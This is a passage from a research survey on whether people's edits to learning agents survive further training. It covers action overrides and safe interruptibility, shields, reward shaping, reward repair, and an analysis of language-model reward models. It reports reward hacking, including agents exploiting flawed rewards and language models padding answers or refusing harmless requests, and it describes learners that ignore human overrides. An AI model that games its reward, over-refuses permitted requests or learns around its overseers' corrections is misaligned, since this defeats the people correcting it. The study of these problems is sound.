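Doubling the training didn't improve Pac-Man's results on these levels, while the rules raised the reward by about a quarter. More training on the same reward therefore doesn't reliably produce a correction, even when that correction would raise the reward. But the rules don't change the network, so its old decisions return without the monitor. Tappler and colleagues leave building the rules into the network to future work.

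*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes making this separation permanent. The agent would consult an external, readable set of rules and preferences whenever it acts, and people would edit this set instead of the policy. This would make edits easy to audit and to preserve through retraining, but it would not show what the policy would do without the rules.

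LEGIBLE also accepts only rules that raise the reward. This works in Pac-Man, where the reward reflects what the designers want. In Seaquest, it would reject the diver rule unless surfacing improved the score.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) use a similar criterion to simplify distilled trees. One of their methods removes the least-visited parts of a tree, replays the game and keeps the cut only if the average reward stays above a floor. For a simulated lunar lander, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The smaller tree is much easier to read, but the method protects a rule only as far as the reward depends on it. On the edited Seaquest program, it could remove the diver line and count the cut as a success.

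### Rules that people write and training changes

A few studies do train policies after people have shaped them. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked people, most of whom had little or no experience developing AI, to teach an agent to drive in a racing game. Users gave instructions such as "Desired speed is 70", and a language model turned these into a program that determined which quantities affected steering, acceleration and braking. Training then adjusted the program's numbers to fit the users' own driving.

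Half of the 34 participants used this system, and the other half trained an ordinary neural network from demonstrations alone. The two groups' agents were about equally fast on their training track under normal conditions. The agents with instructions were faster on new tracks and when the researchers disturbed their actions. Their users had also supplied little more than half as much demonstration data. A structure that people chose can therefore survive training and make a policy more robust.

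Training can still change the numbers inside that structure. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent treats the slow speed as fast. Similarly, reinforcement learning might keep an edited rule's test for a diver but move its threshold to a value that no diver ever reaches. InterPReT does not test this, because its agents learn by imitation and have no reward that could conflict with the instructions.

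Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, come closer. In their method, a person writes a decision tree, which becomes the agent's starting policy, and reinforcement learning then changes it. The tree's tests are soft, so the agent follows a rule only with some probability. In their example, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the person's rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre. With the cart two units to the right, the agent moves left with probability 0.88 and right with 0.12. In the model above, p(1 − p) is then about 0.11, so training can weaken the rule if moving right earns more reward.

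Silva and Gombolay also reversed parts of the starting rules at random, and report that their agents coped well with these mistakes in the pole-balancing task and a lunar-landing game. This is reassuring when the person is wrong and the reward is right. In Seaquest, the person would be right and the reward wrong, so the same ability to recover from rules that lower reward would work against the rescue rule. Tambwekar (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, also starts from human rules, given in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning has changed the policy, the system explains the final policy to the user, who could then see whether a rule had survived.

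In both cases the human rules come first, so the agent has no learned habit to overcome. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, gave human advice to agents that were already learning. An observer wrote instructions in a simple programming language, and the method built them into the network that estimated the value of actions, as they explain in their earlier paper, *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. Reinforcement learning then continued, which in their words "further integrates and refines the advice". Good advice raised the expected reward whenever in training the agents received it.

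This is the nearest precedent for resuming training after an edit, but the learner was a neural network that people could not read as a set of rules. A higher reward also doesn't show whether the learner kept the advice, since training might have refined it into something the observer would no longer recognise.

### The missing experiment

Other studies let people edit readable policies but don't train those policies afterwards. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooperative cooking game with an AI partner. Between rounds, ten of them could rewrite the partner's decision tree, while for another ten the partner retrained itself by reinforcement learning for five minutes. In the more complex of two kitchens, teams in both groups improved over the rounds. Nobody received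 both treatments, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning does to a tree that a person has just edited.

In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users repaired the policy of a Super Mario bot by submitting a fix, testing it and trying again, and 92.3% of them got the bot to finish the level. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) retrains the agent after an expert adjusts a decision tree, but the expert never edits the policy. The tree only recognises bad behaviour so that the system can change the reward.

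None of these studies reports resuming reinforcement learning after a person edited a readable policy the agent had learned. The experiment would be quick in a small setting, since SYMPOL trains for a million steps in less than 30 seconds on average. Researchers could take the first DistShift tree, add rules by hand for finding the goal, and resume training on the original grid, where the agent can ignore the goal without losing reward. Moving the goal at intervals would show whether the added rules still worked.

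Checking whether an edit survives further training would take several runs, because trees can change abruptly. Marton and colleagues note that changing one test near the top of a tree can send many situations down different branches. Further training could therefore break an edit by accident, even if the reward did not penalize it. A second set of runs with the new rules frozen would help separate such accidents from failures of the rules themselves.

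## Overriding an agent's actions while it keeps learning

Tappler and colleagues enforced rules on a Pac-Man network that had already stopped learning. If it had kept learning, the rules would also have changed its experience, because it would have received rewards for actions it did not select. What an agent learns from such experience depends on its training algorithm, and researchers have worked this out exactly for simple problems.

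In a simple example, an agent starts in state S and can move to A or B. In A it can select "fast", which gives a reward of 10, or "slow", which gives 4. B has a single action, which gives 6. The episode ends after that action, and rewards are not discounted. After training, the agent goes to A and selects "fast". An expert who thinks "fast" is a mistake then adds a rule that replaces it with "slow", and training continues with the same reward function. The most reward the agent can now get is 6, by going to B.

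### Selected and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases as a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the five parts of an ordinary Markov decision process and a sixth, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and use "empirical policy" for the one that is executed and affects the environment.

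In the example, P_A does not change the choice between A and B. In A, it assigns "slow" a probability of 1, whatever π selects. The definition also covers a damaged motor, or a supervisor who intervenes because of what the policy would do in some other state.

In an ordinary process, the best policy can be described in several equivalent ways. It is the policy with the highest total reward, and it also solves certain equations that relate the value of each action to the value of the next. Different learning algorithms rely on different descriptions but normally converge to the same policy. Langlois and Everitt show that the choice of description affects which policy an algorithm learns when the virtual and executed policies differ.

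### What each learner converges to

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the future reward from executing a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The estimates settle when they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the same with or without an override. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody overrode anything.

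In the example, Q(A, fast) is 10 and Q(A, slow) is 4. The Q-learner uses the larger value, so it values going to A at 10 and going to B at 6. It goes to A, selects "fast", executes "slow" and receives 4. More training does not change this, even though going to B would give it 6.

The result depends on two conditions. The agent must record the action it executed, so that the 4 points update its estimate for "slow" and not for "fast". It must also execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a rule that always blocks "fast" prevents. In the example, the estimate for "fast" stays at 10 only because the agent learned it before the expert stepped in. An agent trained under the rule from the start, with all its estimates at 0, would never learn the reward for "fast", so it would value A at 4 and end up choosing B.

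Direct reward maximisers compare whole policies by the total reward they bring in. Evolution strategies, for instance, try out variations of a policy and shift it towards those that score better. Langlois and Everitt show that this objective picks out the best policy with the override in place. Let p be the probability that the agent goes to A, and f the probability that it selects "fast" there. Under the rule, the expected reward is

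4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p.

The reward maximiser therefore reduces p to 0 and goes to B. Since f is no longer in the formula, the reward no longer favours either action in A and gives the learner no incentive to change its initial f.

Neither learner has learned to value "slow". The Q-learner still values it 6 points below "fast", and the reward maximiser avoids the state where the choice arises.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, updates Q(s, a) using the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. One variant, Virtual Sarsa, draws that action from the virtual policy and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. The other, Empirical Sarsa, uses the action that the agent executed after any override, so it accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores any override of the current action. In the example, the executed action is "slow", so going to A is worth only 4 and the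 agent goes to B. If it were in A, it would still select "fast", because Q(A, fast) is still 10.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a process in which the override applies only when the policy selects one particular action with certainty. In this process, no policy is best according to its own values.

They also illustrate their results with causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions such diagrams because people can interpret the same one differently and reach different conclusions. The propositions follow from the equations and do not depend on the diagrams.

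### Lifting the rule

If the expert now removes the rule, the agent can once again execute the action that the expert objected to, so its behavior can show whether the rule fixed its goal or only the symptom.

The Q-learner goes to A and selects "fast", as it did all along, and this time it receives 10. It needs no further training.

The reward maximiser still goes to B at first. Its expected reward is now

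6 + p(6f − 2),

so going to A more often pays if f is above one third. An agent that selected "fast" before the edit probably still has a high f, and further training will then take it back to A. If f is below one third, a small increase in p lowers the reward, and the learner may stay at B for a long time. Langlois and Everitt note that the evolution strategy they used searches locally and can get stuck in this way.

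| Learner | With the rule | What it selects in A | Just after the rule goes | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Goes to A, gets 4 | "Fast" | Goes to A, gets 10 | No change |
| Empirical Sarsa | Goes to B, gets 6 | "Fast" | Goes to B, gets 6 | Goes to A, gets 10, once it has tried A again |
| Reward maximiser | Goes to B, gets 6 | Whatever it selected before | Goes to B, gets 6 | Goes to A, gets 10, unless it gets stuck |

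The override did not change the reward, which still ranks "fast" first. While the rule is in force, the agent does what the expert asked, and that may be enough. But none of these algorithms turns the rule into a preference that would remain after the rule is removed. The same would probably be true of the added line in Seaquest if it stayed fixed while training continued to change the rules below it.

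The table also shows that a lack of corrections is poor evidence that an edit has worked. The rule never needs to override the agent at B, so a log of its interventions would be empty for both Empirical Sarsa and the reward maximiser. To check the edit, the expert would have to put the agent in A and see which action it selects.

### When ignoring the override is the aim

The result for Q-learning has a precedent. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside and sort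 boxes, the job its owners consider less important.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though no further interruption will come. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this as a requirement that, after enough training steps, the learned policy should have the same expected value whether or not people interrupted the agent along the way. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be repaired by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to overrides of any kind.

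Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward, so an agent that ignores interruptions as it learns ends up with the right policy. If an expert overrides an agent because its reward is wrong, the same theorem implies that Q-learning will preserve the mistake.

Their proof also has to account for blocked actions, so they let the probability of an interruption, θ, rise towards 1 slowly. Suppose that on the nth visit to a state the agent explores at random with probability c/√n, and that its own choice gets through with probability at least c′/√n. With m actions available, the agent executes each with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent still executes every action infinitely often.

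A reward maximiser behaves differently if the expert's rule replaces "fast" only some of the time, with probability θ. Selecting "fast" in A then gives an average reward of 10 − 6θ, which is more than B's 6 whenever θ is below two thirds. The reward maximiser therefore goes back to A well before the rule has disappeared.

That matters for a common proposal for withdrawing an override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents rely too much on a shield, an automatic override, if it suddenly switches off. The paper suggests applying the shield with some probability instead, so that the agent experiences negative rewards for the actions the shield had blocked. This makes sense when those actions do get negative rewards. In the example, the blocked action gets the higher reward, so gradual withdrawal would only teach the agent that "fast"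 gives a reward of 10.

### Experiments in small environments

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. The simplest test used a grid four squares wide and two high, with a bottle of whisky between the agent and its goal. Walking over the bottle earned a small reward, but from then on a random action replaced the agent's choice 90% of the time, usually moving it away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to walk over the bottle, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to go round it. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in every training run.

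The whisky stands for damage to the agent, so ignoring the override is clearly a fault here. The algorithms divided in the same way in another grid, where a supervisor could interrupt the agent. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converged to the policy that would have been best without interruptions, while the other two took the interruptions into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning could have avoided the whisky if it had recorded the action it selected instead of the one it executed. Designers can therefore decide which overrides a learner ignores, provided they know in advance which ones it should ignore.

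In a third environment, the agent could exploit a flaw in the reward. If a supervisor found that the policy would do this, the supervisor ended the episode with a 3-point penalty. Because of how the experiment's program broke ties, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started out behaving as the designers intended and earned nearly 2 points per episode. Training then led them to try to exploit the flaw. The supervisor kept blocking them, and their average reward fell to nearly −3. This happened in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt still consider these two learners arguably the most preferable of the four, because their behaviour makes the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

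### What carries over to neural networks

The convergence proofs of Langlois and Everitt are for learners that store a separate number for every state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so its estimate for "fast" could drift while it learns about other things. (Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in far more general environments, but no computer could run it.)

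The SCoBots also learned Pong with a different algorithm, PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, rather than with Q-learning or an evolution strategy. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple method of this type, on a problem with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0 and −1. The override tended to substitute the actions the policy was least likely to choose. The evolution strategy adapted to this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning always selected the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and did worst, averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

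Which action the learner records also matters a lot with neural networks, and practice varies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the executed action, since otherwise they credit outcomes to actions that never happened. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that algorithms which learn only from their current policy, such as PPO, have to record the action the policy selected. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training PPO agents behind a safety filter, records the selected action so that the policy can adapt to the filter's corrections.

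Recording the selected action makes the override look like part of the environment. In the example, "fast" and "slow" then both seem to yield 4. The learner goes to B and has no incentive to favor either action in A.

If the rule is permanent, this is a good outcome, because the agent earns 6 and the Q-learner earns 4. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If a filter blocks only actions that would make a later failure unavoidable, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much, with the same filter on, as the best policy that is safe by itself. The guarantee does not cover running the policy without the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already acknowledged this limit for shields that correct an agent's choices. The agent never has to learn to avoid the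 actions the shield replaces, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, show how this can happen. Their filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so many different unsafe actions lead to the same result and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish unsafe actions that are close to being safe from those that are further away. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy never learned to choose a safe action itself, even though the best action was safe. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every correction. In the example, this would make "slow" better than "fast" in A, but the expert would then be editing the reward as well as the actions.

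An override can also disrupt the later behaviour of an agent with a memory, even if it does not change what the agent has learned to pursue. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines drone-navigation agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next. Temporary overrides left less information about the task in that memory, and the risk of a collision rose after the agent got control back.

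In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested how trained networks behave once a safety filter is removed. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, and the filter prevented every collision during training. Without it, robots trained with soft actor-critic, which adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimated value, collided in 98.3% of episodes. Robots trained with implicit Q-learning collided in 8.0%. With 16 robots instead of three, both kinds collided in every episode.

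Unlike the Q-learning in the theorems, implicit Q-learning learns only from actions in its records, and it trains the policy to imitate the executed ones, with more weight on those that turned out well. If all the records dated from after the expert's edit, they would contain only "slow" in A, and the learner would select "slow" there even without the rule. It would still go to B, which gives more reward. But if the records also included episodes from before the edit, the learner would probably return to "fast" because of its 10 points. An expert who wants this kind of learner to adopt a rule should therefore consider deleting the old records.

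The robots' reward also penalised collisions, so it favoured the same behaviour as the filter, yet the policies trained with the filter still failed without it. An expert whose rule conflicts with the reward has even less reason to expect the agent to keep following the rule once it is no longer enforced.

Gadipudi and colleagues largely solved the problem by also training the policies to copy the filter's corrections in artificial states just short of a collision. With three robots, there were then no collisions with either algorithm. With 16, the collision rates were 7% for implicit Q-learning and 13% for soft actor-critic. Unlike an override, this training puts the correction into the policy itself. The researchers did not keep training the policies after removing the filter, so it is unknown whether the copied behaviour would survive under a reward that favoured something else.

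## Patching the reward function

An expert can change an agent's reward instead of overriding its actions. If the new reward is right, further training should reinforce the correction. But people write patches much as they wrote the faulty reward, and a patch can have its own loopholes.

### Which bonuses leave the best policy alone

A common patch is a bonus for getting closer to a target. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle riding along a row of four squares to a goal. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, the last step to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first square to the goal therefore gives a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

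Suppose a designer now adds a reward of 3 points for every step along the row towards the goal. The direct route earns 106. But a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. The agent can always earn more by making another round trip before reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

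The solution is to penalise the agent for moving back. The four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. The agent gains points equal to any rise in potential and loses points equal to any fall. A step back now loses 4 points, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. Every route from the first square to the goal earns a total bonus of 9 points, so the bonus no longer favours one route over another.

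In general, the designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over a run of T steps, the added rewards, discounted like all others, come to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, and discounting shrinks the other term towards zero in a long run. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same result in terms of action values: the bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

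*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even a wrong potential keeps all policies in the same order. It may slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the potential at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions, which designers usually ensure by setting it to zero wherever an episode can end. It also warns that single steps round a loop can still carry a positive bonus. If Φ is −10 everywhere except at the end, where it is zero, and γ is 0.99, each step before the end earns 0.1. An agent that never finishes collects a discounted total of 10, the same as an agent that goes straight to the end.

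The theorem has a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other bonus for moving between states is safe in every environment.

This guarantee helps when the reward is right but hard to learn from, but it also means that a potential-based bonus cannot correct a wrong reward. In state A of the earlier example, "fast" gives a reward of 10 and "slow" gives 4. A potential shifts both by the same amount, so "fast" stays 6 points ahead. To reverse the order, the expert would have to give up the guarantee and penalize "fast" by more than 6 points. With a penalty of 7, "slow" becomes the better action in A, but the agent then avoids A and goes to B for a reward of 6.

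### Expert rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing

Delfosse and colleagues patched the rewards of two Atari games for their SCoBots, the agents that had followed the opponent in Pong. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top to rescue her joey from monkeys. According to the researchers, punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and fight.

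The patch rewards progress towards the joey. On the lowest of the four floors, the agent earns a point for each pixel it moves to the right, and the rewarded direction alternates with each floor above. Moving up earns a fifth of a point per pixel. Moving the wrong way loses the same number of points that moving the right way earns. Agents trained with this reward completed the level in every evaluation. Their average score was 4,050, against 2,777 for the unedited agents and 3,035 for the human reference.

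In Skiing, the agent receives a time penalty of 3 to 7 points at each step. At the end, it receives a large reward that depends on how many pairs of flags it has skied between. The unedited agents averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for downhill speed. The resulting agents averaged −6,530, about 83% of the way from random play to the human reference of −4,336.

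### Comparing the patches with the theorem

Delfosse and colleagues do not compare these rewards with the theorem, so the comparison here is an analysis of their published code and formulas.

The Kangaroo patch is close to potential-based. On any one floor, the horizontal reward equals the change in position, so pacing back and forth earns almost nothing. But the code seems to suspend the reward just after the agent loses a life, so the agent isn't penalised for the lost ground and can earn reward for the same progress again. The patch also leaves out the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, gaining a pixel now and losing it 100 steps later still yields a net discounted reward of 0.63, which favours staying near the joey.

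A level with two ladders between the same floors would create a larger loophole. If the ladders were 50 pixels apart, the agent could walk right on the bottom floor, climb up, walk left and climb down. The vertical rewards would cancel, and each lap would earn 100 points.

Without such a loop, the trip to the joey adds several hundred points at most, while the scores are in the thousands. So the patch probably did more to help agents discover the rescue than to change its value in points. The scores support this, because agents that went for the joey scored about 1,270 points more, and they should have scored less if punching monkeys were the best way to earn points. Punching may just have been the easiest policy to find.

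There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Pixel-based agents averaged 13,297 on an older version of Kangaroo, and Delfosse and colleagues do not report whether those agents rescued the joey. If they earned that score by punching, the game's points do favour punching. The experts had also removed ten of the game's 18 actions for the patched agents, including every action that combines the fire button with a direction. This may have made fighting less convenient, so the patched agents' behaviour can't be attributed to the new reward alone. If training later continued on the game's points alone, the rescue behaviour would be stable only if the highest-scoring policy includes it, and these results don't show whether it does.

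The first Skiing patch was riskier. The appendix gives a formula that bases the reward at each step on the skier's distance from the flags. As printed, it would reward distance rather than closeness, so a sign is presumably missing. This reward is not potential-based, because the skier receives it again for every step spent in a good position. If being between the flags earned 8 points a step and the time penalty were 5, standing still there would earn a net 3 points a step until the episode ended. The Pong reward for staying level with the ball was also given at every step, but staying level is at least useful to the player.

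The formula in the main text instead uses the change in distance since the previous step. With the sign corrected, this is nearly potential-based and gives no reward for standing still, so the skier's stopping fits the appendix formula better. If the final agents used the main-text formula, the switch to changes in distance may have helped as much as the reward for speed.

The speed reward itself changes which policy is optimal. Without discounting, the rewards for downhill speed would add up to the distance covered, so a slow finisher would earn as much from them as a fast one. The speed reward would then be potential-based if every episode ended at the finish line. But a skier who stops is still on the slope when time runs out, and the reward has no term to correct for the missing distance. It therefore favours finishing over stopping, as the designers intended.

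The original Skiing reward was for passing between flags, so it was not clearly wrong, but it came late. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The patch gave the agent earlier signals about the same task, and the improvement in the game's own score suggests that those signals were good.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

The stopping skier is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without achieving what its designers intended. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) discusses two formal definitions. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching policies can raise the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a stand-in reward that correlates with the true reward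 under some reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

Designers usually deal with reward hacking by trial and error, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Skiing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward that a person wrote and adds a learned correction g:

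repaired reward(s, a, s′) = original reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g is a neural network that outputs zero everywhere in the first round. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records runs of both that policy and a reference policy. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, and might imitate a few human demonstrations. A judge compares pairs of runs, one from each policy, and picks the better run. The method then fits g to all the comparisons so far and starts the next round with the updated reward.

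To fit g, the method assumes that the judge prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the runs' total repaired rewards. This assumption doesn't determine which run's reward g should change. If the original reward gives a hacked run 10 points and an honest run 6, and the judge prefers the honest one, g could lower the hacked run's total or raise the honest run's.

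Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that steer the correction g towards lowering the reward of the hacked run. When the original reward ranks a pair of runs correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction small on both runs. When the original reward ranks the pair wrongly, the second keeps the correction small on the run that the judge preferred. Both penalties fade as the method collects more pairs that the original reward ranked correctly.

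They tested the method in four simulated environments where the faults were already known.

| Environment | What the original reward gets wrong | What agents do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden (a small grid) | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Go to the sprinkler and stay there | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | It pays for average speed | Block the slip road so that other cars can't join | 361 |
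| Insulin dosing | It puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifice the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Pandemic rules | It omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |

A judge would have to watch fewer runs than there are comparisons. In the garden, for instance, the method records 19 runs of each policy and compares every run of one with every run of the other, so the judge would watch only 38 runs per round to make all 361 comparisons.

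After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better policies than all the alternatives in every environment except traffic, where the method tied with learning a reward from comparisons alone. The alternatives also included learning a correction without the two penalties and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in every environment, and its policies were better than the reference policies. With nine runs per method, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in each environment except traffic.

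The garden shows why some alternatives failed. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned a reward from scratch rewarded the agent each time it entered a tomato square, although the true reward is given only for the first visit. The agent stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly, much as the bicycle agent collected its bonus. Without its two penalties, the researchers' own method gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did. That policy watered only three tomatoes, and the agent copied it instead of looking for the rest.

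Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic environments, new policies with different random starting points did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Training for more steps than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic environments, but performance in the insulin environment eventually got worse. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

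This is some of the most direct evidence on retraining after an edit, and it is fairly encouraging, but the decline in the insulin environment is a reason for caution. The faulty reward remains under the correction, and the method learns the correction only from runs it has seen. A policy that trains for longer may reach situations where the correction is too weak, though the researchers do not establish that this caused the decline.

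The experiments don't show whether a repaired reward can correct a policy that has already learned to hack the old one. In each round, the researchers started the new policy from the reference policy or, in the garden, from random settings, instead of continuing to train the policy that had hacked the reward.

The judge was also a program that knew the true reward, but it made some random errors. In the garden, the method coped with slightly more errors than this. The method's performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a comparison the judge had got right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time. The method also needs the original reward to contain some useful information. It did not reach near-optimal performance in the garden when the researchers started from a random reward.

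A repair can also stop too early. Once the agent does better than the reference policy, the original reward may rank every new pair correctly, which leaves the method little to correct even if a much better policy exists. Assuming error-free judgements over all pairs of runs, the theoretical guarantee is only that the policy will be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. In the garden, a policy that waters three tomatoes could meet that guarantee. The researchers found that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well in practice, but using one makes the guarantee very weak.

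### Removing features from a language model's reward

The rewards so far were formulas that a person could read. Developers of language models often use a reward model instead, a second network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. Its faults are harder to find. For example, it may give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better, and the language model then learns to pad its answers.

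Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct such a reward in a form that people can inspect and edit. They don't need access to the original reward model. They compare the language model's answers before and after it trained on that reward, and assume that

R(x, y) = log[π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt x,

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y. An answer that became more likely must have earned a higher reward. The constant has no effect on the model's choices, because it shifts all answers to a prompt equally, just as a potential shifts all actions in a state.

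The researchers trained a new network to estimate R. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the later model and four from the earlier one, and learns to give the later model's answer the highest score. They checked the result against five known reward models and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Language models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, close to the 50% that identical models would get.

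A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the reconstructed reward into a sum of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. To find suspicious features, Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 answers that people have already identified as reward hacking. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward on those answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured long answers, they flagged 22 features, which covered elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. For a reward that made a model too cautious, they flagged 19, including features for stock refusals and hedging.

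They then retrained the language models in four ways. The table shows results from two experiments, one with a known true reward for comparison and one in which the model was refusing too many harmless requests.

| Treatment | True reward | Original reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stop paying for the flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
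| Charge for the flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap their average contribution | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Imitate the model's own best answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

All four treatments start with the language model that had learned to exploit the reward, so they test whether a patched reward can change existing behaviour. Most of the improvement came from no longer rewarding the flagged features. This removed about five sixths as many refusals as penalising the features did, and a similar share of the gap between the two rewards, even though training included a penalty for moving far from the model's old behaviour. Padding and refusals may displace content that earns reward in other ways, so training would favour dropping them even if they were not penalised.

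The models did not become less careful overall. They refused 91.2% of harmful requests with the penalty, compared with 89.8% before. In the one experiment where the true reward was known, it rose, which is some evidence that the models had not just moved to other ways of exploiting the reward. In the others, the researchers measured only faults they already knew about, such as excess length or refusals, and could have missed a new one.

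The feature search in their method has the same weakness. It needs examples of the hacking, so it can't be expected to find a kind that nobody has noticed. The main experiments also used a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Beigi and colleagues did not train the corrected models further, and their edit changes only the reconstructed reward. The original reward model still gives extra points for padding and needless refusals. If developers used it for another round of training, they would reward the language model for returning to both behaviors.

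## Clinicians editing a medical risk model

Beigi and colleagues had to reconstruct a hidden reward before splitting it into features and removing some of them. Some medical risk models are sums of readable parts from the start, so a doctor can change one part and see exactly which predictions change. These models also learn from fixed records instead of by trial and error, so we can work out exactly how further training affects an edit.

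### One curve per feature

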